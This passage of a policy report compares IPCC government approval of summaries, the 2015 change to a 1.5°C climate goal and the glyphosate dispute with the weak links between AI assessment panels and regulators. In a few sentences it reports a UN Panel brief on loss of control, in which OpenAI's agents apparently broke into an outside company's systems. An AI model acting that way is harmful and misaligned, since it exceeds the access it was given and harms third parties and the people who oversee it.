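Governments influence an IPCC report long before the final session. They agree on its outline, and some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" at that stage, according to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*. Scientists then draft the chapters on their own. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second for at least eight weeks. The working group's co-chairs draft the Summary for Policymakers alongside the chapters, and governments send written comments on its final version before they meet. These comments show the authors which sentences governments will contest. Some authors prepare to defend those sentences, but others may censor themselves and drop a finding before any delegate asks for its removal.

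The IPCC approval session usually lasts a week. Delegates work through the summary one sentence at a time, with the authors present. If a few delegations dislike a sentence, they discuss it with the authors in a huddle. If many do, the chair sets up a contact group, which is led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country and meets separately, sometimes for days. If delegates still disagree, the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or governments can agree to delete the sentence. De Pryck notes that governments are reluctant to be named in a footnote, and judges that most of their interventions make the text clearer.

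In a fact sheet, the IPCC (2024) distinguishes three levels of government endorsement. Governments *approve* a summary line by line, *adopt* the longer text of a Synthesis Report section by section, and *accept* the chapters of a full report as a whole. By accepting the chapters, they agree that the text gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, but the cover must state that they have not approved the contents in detail.

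The authors' power over the summary's wording is largely informal. The procedures ask governments to consult the lead authors so that the summary matches the full report, but they give the authors no veto. In practice, according to De Pryck, governments can hardly change a statement without the authors' consent, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if they did. Authors can therefore usually stop a delegate from inserting a claim that the chapters do not support. They are much less able to prevent deletions, because a summary that leaves out a true finding is still consistent with the chapters.

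Authors can also threaten to resign. The philosopher John Broome, whose account De Pryck cites, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 Synthesis Report. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed the next day.

### The Berlin session of 2014

In Berlin, governments had to approve a 33-page summary of more than 2,000 pages on how to limit climate change. The authors had already received over 38,000 comments from experts and governments. *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2014) records the session in detail. *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting* (Raman) covers the same week for the Third World Network, which supports developing countries' positions. The table compares what the authors proposed with what governments approved.

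| Subject | Authors' proposal | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | Burning them caused 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010 | Fossil fuels and industrial processes caused about 78% of the growth from 1970 to 2010, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010 |
| Sectors | Energy supply and industry caused about 75% of the growth from 2000 to 2010 | Energy supply caused 47%, industry 30%, transport 11% and buildings 3% |
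| Subsidies | Cutting fossil fuel subsidies can reduce emissions and leave society better off, depending on the context | Cutting subsidies in various sectors can reduce emissions, depending on the context |
| Emissions by country group | Four figures and several passages of text | Nothing |
| International cooperation | Eight long paragraphs over two pages | Six short paragraphs on half a page |

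Delegates improved some of the text. The figures for each sector are more informative for a minister than the authors' combined 75%. Delegates kept the finding on fossil fuels, although Saudi Arabia had proposed removing the words "fossil fuels" and covering a longer period. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, warned that headlines would report its removal "at the behest of a few countries". Delegates cut more from the sentence on subsidies, which no longer singled out fossil fuels or mentioned the benefit to society.

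The longest dispute was about how to group countries. The draft sorted them into four income groups, using the World Bank's categories. According to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, one deleted graph showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries, such as China, rose steeply after 2000 and nearly matched those of high-income countries by 2010. Another deleted graph showed that median emissions per person were still 13 tonnes a year in high-income countries and 1.4 tonnes in low-income ones. The first graph suggested that China and other emerging economies should do more, and the second suggested the same for the United States and the rich Gulf states.

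Raman names 15 developing countries that objected to graphs that grouped countries by income, including China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and the Maldives. Governments were negotiating a new climate agreement for 2015, and the existing UN convention gave the heaviest duties to a list of developed countries. The objectors feared that income groups would divide the developing countries and shift duties onto some of them. Raman reports that some developed countries called the data the "weapon" they needed in those negotiations.

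The objectors also had a better scientific reason than the authors' supporters allowed. The authors had kept each country in one income group for the whole period from 1970 to 2010, even if its income changed. Suppose two countries were both poor in 1970 and each emitted 100 million tonnes a year. By 2010 one has industrialised and emits 500 million, while the other is still poor and emits 120 million. Grouping them by 2010 income shows a fivefold rise in the richer group's emissions and a rise of a fifth in the poorer group's. Grouping them by 1970 income shows one poor group whose emissions have roughly tripled. Both results are correct, but only the first identifies a kind of country that negotiators might ask to do more.

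The authors replied that income was the strongest single determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and that the objectors' alternatives would hide how little the poorest countries emit. A contact group argued for three days. Sweden offered an explanatory footnote, the Netherlands offered new wording, and the authors offered to remove the word "income" from almost all of the section. The objectors rejected each offer. The co-chairs then proposed deleting the figures, and the plenary agreed. The flaw in the income method cannot explain why the plenary also deleted a figure that grouped emissions by region, an alternative the objectors had themselves suggested.

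On the last night, governments argued over whether the summary could refer readers to the chapters that contained the deleted material, and eventually removed those references too. In Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*, one author thought a joint threat to withdraw might have worked, but at 4:30 a.m. the authors were scattered around the room, some of them half asleep, and nobody organised one.

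### The text on international cooperation

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, co-led the chapter on international agreements. The plenary reached his part of the summary at about 10 p.m. on the last Friday, and the co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) reports that the group deleted almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples. One or two countries were sometimes enough to remove a sentence. The approved version mentions that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, offers lessons on participation and environmental effectiveness, but omits the lessons themselves.

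The income groups had divided richer from poorer countries, but Stavins wrote that nearly all delegates in this group behaved alike. They rejected whatever might weaken their position in the climate negotiations, in which several of them took part. China, Brazil and others, for instance, wanted the summary to describe the UN convention as the "primary" forum on climate change. The United States refused, and the delegates settled on "main". Stavins did not blame the delegates, who he wrote were doing their jobs. He argued that the IPCC had created an "irreconcilable conflict of interest" by asking negotiators to approve an assessment of their own negotiations.

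The working group's three co-chairs answered Stavins in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014). They pointed out that the authors had also agreed to the final text, but the authors had to choose between a short section and one that governments would not approve.

Both sides agreed that the cuts had not affected the chapters or the Technical Summary, a longer digest that governments do not approve line by line. Those texts still include the material on income groups. Saudi Arabia and others recorded their "substantial disagreement" with the use of income groups there, and Raman counted 12 developing countries that registered reservations, but they accepted the report. Stavins urged the IPCC to publicise the Technical Summary and the chapters' own summaries instead of the approved text. Officials can still find the deleted findings, but a busy minister is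 unlikely to read beyond the approved summary.

### What the authors concluded

Three groups of the report's authors published explanations in *Science* in July 2014. *Getting Serious about Categorizing Countries*, by the political scientist David Victor and two colleagues, defended the deleted analysis and objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had spent years reviewing. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) quotes Victor as wanting a firmer separation between scientists and diplomats but doubting that governments would ever agree to one. He suggested that the public look more to national climate assessments.

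Navroz Dubash and two other lead authors drew the opposite conclusion in *Political Implications of Data Presentation*. Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*, quotes their view that approval is "precisely what makes the IPCC distinct from any number of technical reports". They thought more and earlier discussion between scientists and governments would help, and that shielding the scientists would make the summary less useful for policy.

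Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, and Jan Minx, who ran the working group's support unit, wrote the third paper, *Mapmakers and Navigators, Facts and Values*. It compared scientists to mapmakers who chart possible routes and policymakers to navigators who choose one. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Edenhofer denied that governments had turned the text into a summary *by* policymakers. He thought the main difficulty was that facts and values are hard to separate in policy assessments, and that no procedural change would remove it.

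The dispute over income groups supports Edenhofer and Minx, since choosing the grouping partly meant choosing which comparison mattered. It gives less support to Dubash's remedy, because governments had been consulted early and had barely raised the problem. Victor told Howard that almost none of the 38,000 comments had hinted at the coming fight. The authors did have one late warning. Raman reports that a few weeks earlier, in Yokohama, governments had removed a similar classification from the IPCC's summary on climate impacts.

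The kind of finding that governments cut matters more to the corrective argument than the amount. Governments accepted a statement that fossil fuels drove most of the growth in emissions, but they deleted graphs that implied which countries should act and most of an evaluation of agreements they had made themselves. A finding that a regulator's threat model is wrong is also a judgement on something governments have made. If governments had to approve the UN Panel's reports, they might accept a general warning about AI agents, but a statement that the EU's training threshold misses most serious harms would need the consent of the governments that adopted the threshold.

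### What approval is worth

Defenders of approval argue that governments cannot later disown what they have approved. In 2009 Pachauri told a UN summit that the governments represented there had approved the IPCC's 2007 report and so had "full ownership" of its contents. De Pryck writes that diplomats generally expect approved statements to go unchallenged in other negotiations. Campaigners have also used approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. IPBES, the assessment body for biodiversity, has copied the procedure.

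But governments can distance themselves from a text they have approved. After they approved the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming, the United States had a statement added to the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference that followed, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report. De Pryck does not suggest that any of them challenged a particular finding there, so approval may have limited what they could say, but it did not oblige them to act on the report.

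How far a government is bound also depends on what it agreed to. *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (De Pryck, 2021) examines how governments and scientists negotiated the 2014 Synthesis Report and concludes that they reached consensus on the document as a whole, not on each statement in it. They built the text from compromises made at different stages, and both authors and governments wanted it to reflect their own perspectives. A government may therefore have accepted a sentence it disliked because it had won another elsewhere. Quoting that sentence back at the government later is a weaker argument than Pachauri's speech implied.

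Government approval still gives a finding more weight than scientists can give it alone. Charles Kolstad, another of the report's authors, complained to Howard that "any diplomat can veto any sentence", but thought it would be a mistake to move policymakers away from the process. He was gratified that the diplomats cared so much about the contents. Governments argued about the summary until dawn, which suggests they did not expect to ignore it.

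### Delay, deadlock and absence

The approval session for the IPCC's latest Synthesis Report ended 49 hours late, according to the IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and the overrun raised concerns about inclusivity. Delegates who cannot extend their stay lose their say on the last sentences, which are often the hardest to settle. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concluded from the Bulletin's account that large emitters, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had weakened the report's summary. The IISD reported that no single delegation had dominated, but several could still have pushed for similar changes.

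A two-day delay hardly matters in a cycle of six or seven years, but preparing for approval takes longer. Governments must receive the draft of a Synthesis Report eight weeks before the session. The UN Panel had about four months between its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, and its July report. Eight weeks of government review followed by a week of line-by-line discussion would have left its members about eight weeks to write the report.

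Governments can also delay a report without changing its wording. The IPCC's members decide the work plan and schedule of each report together, which is how the deadlock over the current cycle's timetable arose. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Inside the IPCC 61st Plenary Meeting* shows that the publication dates were already under discussion in 2024, after talks at the previous meeting in Istanbul. Even an accurate and complete report may have no effect on the 2028 global stocktake if it comes out too late. The UN Panel does not face this problem, because the General Assembly's resolution requires a report every year.

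In January 2026 the United States announced that it would withdraw from the IPCC and the UN climate convention, as part of a wider retreat from international bodies. Under the IPCC's procedures, every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization is a member of the IPCC, so withdrawal probably means in practice that American officials stop taking part. The next summaries may therefore include statements that American delegates would have resisted. But approval creates a shared commitment only among the governments that take part, so the United States, one of the largest emitters, will be able to say that it never approved the summaries.

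### Why the AI bodies have no approval stage

The UN Panel could have had closer ties to governments. The first draft of the resolution, from March 2025, provided for two bodies (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). The General Assembly would have elected an advisory committee of 40 people, serving in a personal capacity, and the Secretary-General would have appointed a committee of 20 experts. The final resolution merged them into one panel of 40 experts. The Assembly votes on the panel's members but not on what they write.

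Richer states had refused the light guiding role that developing countries wanted for governments. Oweke adds that politicisation has made it increasingly difficult for the IPCC to approve its reports, a recent example that supported the refusal. But developing countries had reasons besides a wish to censor. Researchers and companies in China and a few rich countries produce most of the published work on advanced AI. In Berlin, smaller countries had been able to challenge a World Bank classification and win a fuller passage on equity and sustainable development. Without some formal role, a government that thinks a report rests on other countries' assumptions can only complain after publication.

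The refusal also left the panel more dependent on its chairs and its secretariat. Because no plenary of governments sets the panel's rules, its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write and apply them. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN's digital office as the secretariat and hoped for a team drawn from across the UN system. The digital office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies.

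The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gained freedom and speed by not using the IPCC's approval procedure. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) announced the panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach within months of the event, and the panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York. The announcement warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Under the IPCC's procedure, that sentence would have needed the consent of the United States, which had voted against appointing the panel's members and is home to OpenAI, whose agents caused the breach.

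The IPCC's leaders have told governments that they own its summaries. Governments have less responsibility for the contents of the Safety Report, on which their nominees only advise. The report's Second Key Update, which the UK government published in November 2025, carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

Approval would probably also work worse for AI than for climate. *Scientific Consensus and International Climate Cooperation* (Hai 2021) uses a dataset of exchanges between states and scientists in the IPCC and finds that states could influence its reports most where the science was uncertain. Delegates who want a softer sentence need a plausible scientific reason, which is easier to find when scientists disagree. AI experts disagree about much more than climate scientists do, so delegates would find such reasons much more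 often.

### Amendment by a two-thirds majority

Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise between the IPCC's political review and no political review. The General Assembly would elect 40 states to an advisory council for three-year terms. Some seats would be reserved for each region, and the leading AI countries would be expected to take part. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without ties to industry or government would write the yearly report, and any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent. The council could change the experts' wording only by a two-thirds majority, and the same majority would approve the finished report if the council could not reach consensus.

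Morse and colleagues chose a vote over consensus because the report would appear every year and cover a very wide range of subjects. With a vote, the council could intervene on matters of broad concern, but a few states could not block publication. Morse and colleagues expected governments that had approved a report to publicise it and use it more.

Under this rule, delegates in Berlin would probably have kept the income graphs, with footnotes explaining the objections to fixed income groups. Delegates from 107 countries took part, so deleting the graphs would have required 72 votes, and Raman names only 15 objectors. Because governments dislike appearing in footnotes, some might have dropped weaker complaints instead of signing them.

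On a council of 40, however, 27 states could rewrite a finding against the experts' advice. The 134 developing countries that negotiated together over the UN Panel make up 69% of the UN's 193 members, so a proportional share of the council would be about 28 seats. They would rarely all vote together, as Berlin showed, but if they did, they could change any sentence. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, one government that sides with the experts can block a bad amendment, so the worst likely outcome is that the summary leaves something out. A two-thirds vote could put a false statement in the summary under the experts' names.

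If the whole report needed approval, fourteen states could threaten to withhold it and might win changes they could never get by amendment. Such a group would be easy to assemble if a report criticised the approach of several large economies at once.

The right to add footnotes is the more promising half of the proposal. A government that rejected a finding would have to explain why in public, and the finding would stay in the report. The council could also keep a power to amend if the experts had to confirm that each new wording matched the evidence, which is roughly the check that the IPCC's authors provide in practice. Governments would feel less ownership of such a report than of an IPCC summary. But the United States, whose companies build many of the most advanced models, would probably not have joined the council however it was designed, because it rejects any UN role in governing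 AI.

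## Earlier cases: when an assessment changed what a regime aimed at, and when it did not

In 2010 the members of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) agreed to keep global warming below 2°C and scheduled a review of that limit. Scientists then told them that 2°C was not safe, and in 2015 they adopted a stricter goal. This is the best precedent for the last step of the corrective argument, where the people who run a regime must answer a finding against its threat model. Also in 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency found that the weedkiller glyphosate probably causes cancer. Regulators in Europe and the United States examined the same question and kept their own conclusions.

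### How the 2°C limit came up for review

The 2°C limit on global warming had little science behind it at first. IDDRI, a French policy research institute, traced its early appearances and found that it came neither from compelling evidence nor from an informed choice by negotiators. The economist William Nordhaus used the figure in the 1970s as a rough guide in his calculations, and the EU endorsed it as a maximum in 1996. By then the limit implied that serious harm begins somewhere above 2°C and that people can tolerate anything less.

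Small island states rejected that theory, because rising seas threatened them at warming well below 2°C. At the 2009 Copenhagen summit they asked for a limit of 1.5°C and did not get it. According to Climate Analytics' *Briefing note on the report on the Structured Expert Dialogue* (2015), they instead got an understanding that governments would later review the 2°C limit in light of their concerns.

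A year later, in Cancún, governments made this a formal decision, which UNFCCC's *Relevant decisions of the COP and conclusions adopted by the subsidiary bodies* (2017) reprints. The review had to start in 2013 and end by 2015. It had to consider the best available science and the alternative of 1.5°C, and the convention's annual conference had to "take appropriate action" on the result. In 2012 governments added that the review did not cover the convention itself. Delegates could therefore question the limit, but not the convention's division of duties between rich and poor countries.

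### The expert dialogue

Governments set up a series of meetings, the structured expert dialogue, to supply the science. Between June 2013 and February 2015, 53 experts gave 60 presentations and delegates asked them about 260 questions, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015). Thirty of the experts came from the IPCC, which was then publishing its fifth assessment in stages.

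The dialogue let scientists discuss 1.5°C, which governments had kept out of the IPCC's approved summaries. In Yokohama in March 2014, the IPCC's draft summary on climate impacts included a chart of how risks grow with temperature, with dotted lines at 2°C and 4°C. St Lucia and several other countries asked for a third line at 1.5°C. Other delegations objected that this would prescribe policy, and the governments approved a chart with none of these lines.

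The scientists' answers in the dialogue did not go through such an approval stage. Delegates would quote a passage from an IPCC chapter and ask its authors to confirm it, which put the finding on the convention's record. Two facilitators, one chosen by developed countries and one by developing countries, then wrote the final report themselves.

The facilitators' report, published in May 2015, reduced the discussions to ten messages. In one, they rejected the idea of 2°C as a "guardrail" below which warming is safe. They wrote that at 2°C, many poor people, coral reefs and parts of the Arctic would still face very high risks, and the risk from extreme weather would stay high. They proposed treating 2°C as a "defence line", an upper limit that governments should defend while aiming for less warming.

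The facilitators were more cautious about 1.5°C, because few researchers had studied a world that warm. IPCC experts had to improvise a comparison with 2°C. They graded each major risk on a scale of levels, counted a move from one level to the next as one unit, and estimated that going from 1.5°C to 2°C added half a unit on average. The facilitators admitted that the science on 1.5°C was less robust and that meeting the lower limit would cost more and depend more heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air. They still advised governments to set the limit as low as possible as a precaution. The IPCC could not have given that advice, because it makes no policy recommendations.

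In December 2015 the Paris conference took note of the ten messages and changed the goal to holding warming to "well below 2°C" and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Governments also put this goal into the Paris Agreement.

When governments lowered the temperature limit, they did more than change a setting in Hall's scheme. They also dropped the assumption that had justified the old limit, since they accepted that less warming would significantly reduce the risks even below 2°C. They kept temperature as the measure. The experts had warned that a temperature limit alone could miss changes such as ocean acidification, but the facilitators judged that it served its purpose well.

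### Bargaining or evidence

Island states had been asking for a 1.5°C limit since 2008, before any official review had examined it. Ourbak and Magnan (2017), in *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations*, credit them with getting the expert dialogue onto the agenda and then winning over African, Asian and other vulnerable countries. Ourbak had worked with low-lying countries on behalf of the French presidency of the Paris conference. According to Asia Pacific Report's *#COP21*, 106 of the convention's 195 members supported the limit by the end, while Russia, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela opposed it.

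The finding also made little progress without allies. In June 2015, according to Climate Action Network's *Remember the Science* (2015), Saudi Arabia and others blocked an agreement to pass the dialogue's conclusions to the group negotiating the Paris Agreement. An adviser to St Lucia wrote for Climate Analytics (2015) that the appearance of 1.5°C in the final text in December surprised many governments, which suggests that the experts' report had not settled the question in May.

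Vulnerable countries also had a financial motive to seek a stricter limit, because governments' failure to meet it could support claims for compensation for the damage. Wealthier countries anticipated such claims, and the Paris decision states that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation.

Benjamin and Thomas (2019), in *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, agree that the islands led a long struggle, but conclude that the 1.5°C goal resulted mainly from the expert dialogue. The wording of the Paris Agreement gives them some support. The last of the dialogue's ten messages recommended "keeping warming well below 2 °C", almost exactly the Agreement's phrase, though negotiators may have been using it already. Governments also committed more firmly to staying well below 2°C, where the evidence was stronger, and promised only to "pursue efforts" towards 1.5°C,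 where it was thin. But a compromise between two groups of countries could have produced the same split.

The most plausible account combines both explanations, in which the evidence narrowed what governments could respectably argue and the coalition made them choose. The members of the islands' alliance contain about 5% of the world's people and produce even less of its emissions, so they had little to bargain with. In 2009 their demand won only a promise of a review. By 2015 they had a larger coalition, which the EU and the United States joined in the last days of the conference. They also had an official report, requested by all the governments, that 2°C was not safe, and rich countries could no longer easily defend the old limit as the scientific one. According to UNFCCC's *Summary of the SED*, the experts set out the risks at each level of warming, and governments then "made a political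 choice".

### Asking for the science afterwards

The Paris conference also invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on how the world could stay within it. Governments had adopted the target before they requested this assessment. Most research before Paris had dealt with 2°C, according to *Limiting global temperature increase to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels*, published by IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna. CICERO's *Introducing 1.5* (2018) reports that Hélène Guillemot, who studies the history of climate science, wrote that the new target at first surprised and even shocked many climate scientists.

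*Taking science by surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) treats the 1.5°C report as a case of the IPCC organising research, a role that had received less attention than its influence on policy. Assessors normally review existing research, and scientists tend to study the targets that governments have set. While the official limit was 2°C, there were few studies with which to judge a lower one. The conference broke this circle by asking for the report and encouraging scientists to fill the gaps identified in the dialogue. AI regulation has a similar circle, in which developers mostly test for the risks that regulators list. A government could break it by asking the UN Panel what harm comes from models below the EU's training-compute threshold, even if the panel's first answer were that nobody knows.

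A political request also limits what researchers find, because it determines what they compare. Scientists spent three years comparing 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, two limits that diplomats had chosen, although some experts in the dialogue doubted that a global average was a good guide to local danger. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) describes climate science and politics as codependent. In its account, the target began as a political initiative, and the IPCC then endorsed it by working out what it would require.

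The IPCC published the report in October 2018. Its main comparisons indicated a larger difference between the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming than the dialogue had been able to show.

| | Warming of 1.5°C | Warming of 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, from 2010 levels | About 45% | About 25% |
| Net-zero carbon dioxide emissions | Around 2050 | Around 2070 |
| Further loss of coral reefs | 70–90% | More than 99% |

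Net zero means removing as much carbon dioxide from the air as people emit. The estimate for corals was much worse than in 2015, when experts said that up to half of the reefs might survive at 1.5°C. The report also found that limiting warming to 1.5°C rather than 2°C could halve the number of people exposed to greater water stress caused by climate change. An IPCC participant who wrote about the report in The Conversation's *Climate change* (2018) stressed that the IPCC had never called 2°C safe.

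### The refusal at Katowice

Two months later, Kuwait, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to "welcome" the report at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, and proposed that the conference merely "note" it. A State Department spokesman told Scientific American (*U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*) that the United States was willing to thank the scientists, but that welcoming the report "would denote endorsement". The conference needed consensus, so four countries were enough to block the wording. At the end of the two-week conference, governments agreed to welcome the report's "timely completion" and invited one another to use it.

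The four countries had joined in asking for the report in Paris, but they could still decline to accept its findings. The report's numbers spread without their approval. Pearce and Lindemer, in *Communications*, describe how campaigners turned one paragraph into the slogan that the world had 12 years to prevent dangerous climate change, a claim the IPCC had not made.

Governments also began to adopt the report's date for net zero. The Paris Agreement had already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, but the report's scenarios for 1.5°C required it by about 2050. Britain had a legal target of an 80% cut by 2050. Ministers asked their climate advisers to reconsider it in light of the report, and Parliament changed it to net zero in June 2019. In the Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021, as Taiwan's National Development Council summarises it, governments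 linked the 1.5°C goal to a 45% cut by 2030 and net zero around the middle of the century. These figures are the IPCC's, and the pact needed the consent of the four countries that had refused to welcome the report.

The report was one of several causes. School strikes for the climate began before it came out, renewable energy was getting cheaper, and the United States had a new president by the time of the Glasgow conference. But the governments' targets match the IPCC's figures too closely for coincidence.

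Governments changed their actions much less than their aims. The Glasgow pact recorded that their existing plans would leave emissions in 2030 about 14% above the 2010 level. By 2023 Cointe and Guillemot were calling the 1.5°C target increasingly unreachable and "already almost obsolete".

### Glyphosate: a finding that regulators rejected

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller that Monsanto developed in the 1970s. In March 2015, 17 experts convened by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", the agency's second-highest category. They found sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in laboratory animals and limited evidence that it causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, in people.

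Regulators reached the opposite conclusion. The European Food Safety Authority found in November 2015 that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people, and in 2017 the European Chemicals Agency decided that the evidence did not justify classifying it as a carcinogen. The US Environmental Protection Agency judged it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". The EU renewed glyphosate's approval for five years in 2017 and for ten more in 2023.

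Part of the disagreement arose because the agencies were asking different questions. The IARC asks about *hazard*, which is whether a substance can cause cancer under some conditions. Regulators who decide whether to allow a product must also ask about *risk*, which is how much harm it does at the doses people actually receive. Suppose 10,000 farm workers spray a chemical for decades and their lifetime chance of lymphoma rises from 2% to 3%, which would mean 100 extra cases. Suppose also that 10 million people eat traces of it in food and their chance rises by one in 10 million, which would mean one extra case. The hazard agency would be right to report that the chemical causes cancer, a regulator concerned with food could reasonably allow it on crops, and a regulator concerned with farm workers could reasonably require protective clothing.

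The IARC's categories describe how strong the evidence is, not how large the danger is, so processed meat is in the same top category as tobacco. Findings about AI often have the same limit. The UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach established that AI agents can break into an outside company's systems, but one incident cannot show how often they will. A regulator could accept the whole brief and still decide that its rules were adequate for the risk.

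The distinction does not explain everything, because both European agencies had also assessed the hazard, but using different evidence from the IARC. The IARC relied on publicly available studies, including studies of commercial products that mix glyphosate with other chemicals. The regulators concentrated on glyphosate itself and also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted. They could reply that the IARC had seen less evidence, though critics could object that the additional studies came from the companies. An AI panel that criticised a regulator would probably be in the IARC's position, since developers hold much of the best evidence and only regulators can demand it.

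The IARC may also have been mistaken. The Agricultural Health Study, which follows more than 50,000 American pesticide applicators, found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma in results published in 2018. The European Food Safety Authority had considered the IARC's finding at the European Commission's request and publicly explained why it disagreed, which counts as an answer by the standard set for the school in the nut-allergy example.

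The dispute did change how the EU handles evidence. In 2017 more than a million Europeans signed a petition to ban glyphosate. The Commission refused the ban but proposed a law to publish the safety studies that companies submit for approval of products in the food chain. The EU adopted the law in 2019.

### Ten years of lawsuits

In the United States, the IARC's finding had its main effect in court. Thousands of people with cancer sued Monsanto for failing to warn them about Roundup, and their lawyers relied heavily on the agency's classification. In 2018 a California jury awarded a school groundskeeper $289 million, which judges later cut to about $20 million. Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, announced in 2020 that it would pay around $10 billion to settle most of the claims. The IARC has no power to regulate, but its finding had helped make Roundup very expensive for its maker, even though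 the US regulator still considered the product safe to sell.

The EPA held to its conclusion throughout. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out its assessment of glyphosate's health effects, partly because the agency had not followed its own cancer guidelines. The EPA withdrew its decision on glyphosate but said its scientific findings had not changed.

On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by seven to two that federal pesticide law bars failure-to-warn claims when the EPA has approved a label without a cancer warning, according to Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (2026). In the case under review, a Missouri jury had awarded more than $1 million to John Durnell, who blamed Roundup for his cancer. Such claims make up the vast majority of the Roundup litigation, according to High Plains Journal's *High court sides with Monsanto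 on Roundup cancer warning label* (2026). Monsanto had already proposed a nationwide settlement in February to cover current and future cases. For about a decade the lawsuits had bypassed the EPA's judgement, and they largely ended when the court gave that judgement priority.

### Four conditions

Four conditions might explain why the climate findings changed a regime's aims and the glyphosate finding did not: a scheduled review, an invitation to the experts, a coalition ready to use their findings, and an alternative that decision-makers could adopt. The climate convention's second review of its goal, from 2020 to 2022, helps to separate the effects of these conditions.

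| | Climate goal, 2013–2015 | Climate goal, 2020–2022 | Glyphosate, 2015 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Yes, with a deadline and a promise to act | Yes, but governments ruled out changing the goal | Yes, but regulators reviewed their own conclusions |
| Invitation | Governments asked for the experts | Governments asked for the experts | The IARC chose the subject itself |
| Coalition | More than 100 member governments | None that could reopen the goal | Campaigners, patients and some EU governments |
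| Alternative | 1.5°C, named in advance | Excluded in advance | A ban or a cancer warning |
| Result | New goal | Same goal | Same conclusion |

A scheduled review was not enough to change what a regime aimed at. When the IARC published its finding on glyphosate, the EU's approval of the chemical was about to expire and the EPA had been reviewing it since 2009. The terms of a review matter more than its timing. The Cancún decision told delegates to consider 1.5°C, but the UNFCCC decision that launched the second climate review provided that it would "not result in an alteration or redefinition" of the goal. Experts met governments again in that review, but under its terms they could not change the goal. California's yearly review of SB 53 has a similar but milder limit, because it excludes the definition of catastrophic risk.

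Governments may have had a good reason to fix the goal in advance, since a review with the power to tighten a limit could also loosen it. Countries that had just secured the 1.5°C goal had little to gain from another vote. In 2024, governments even postponed for a year the decision on whether to hold more reviews, according to UNFCCC's *Periodic review of the long-term global goal under the Convention*.

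An invitation mattered mostly because it made the experts answer the question decision-makers faced. The climate dialogue's facilitators reported on the exact limit that governments had to confirm or change. The IARC answered a question about hazard that no regulator had asked it, so regulators could set the answer aside as not addressing their own question.

The two coalitions differed most in their members' access to the decision-makers. The island states were parties to the convention, so they could speak in every meeting and, because the conference works by consensus, had some power to hold up a deal. Roundup users with lymphoma had no comparable role at the EPA and could reach it only through the courts. The people most likely to suffer from a gap in AI rules, such as users of a harmful chatbot, are in a position similar to that of the Roundup users.

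The alternatives also differed in cost, which may explain as much as the other conditions do. A promise to "pursue efforts" towards 1.5°C required no specific action from any one country, whereas a ban on glyphosate would have imposed costs on farmers within a season. In 2017 President Emmanuel Macron promised to end its use in France within three years, but he later gave up because many farmers had no workable substitute. Most changes to an AI regulator's threat model would be more like the ban than the promise. For example, moving the EU's main duties from the most capable models to the most widely used products would immediately impose new costs on some companies and give them a reason to fight the change.

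## What obliges AI regulators to respond

In 2010 the members of the UN climate convention promised to act on a review before they knew what it would find. No government has made a comparable promise to any of the AI bodies, and the corrective argument's fifth premise, that regulators must respond, depends on such promises. The Safety Report has no legal link to regulators, and the UN Panel has a weak one. The EU Panel has the strongest, because the EU's AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to act on a warning from the panel.

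### From the AI summits to the Global Dialogue

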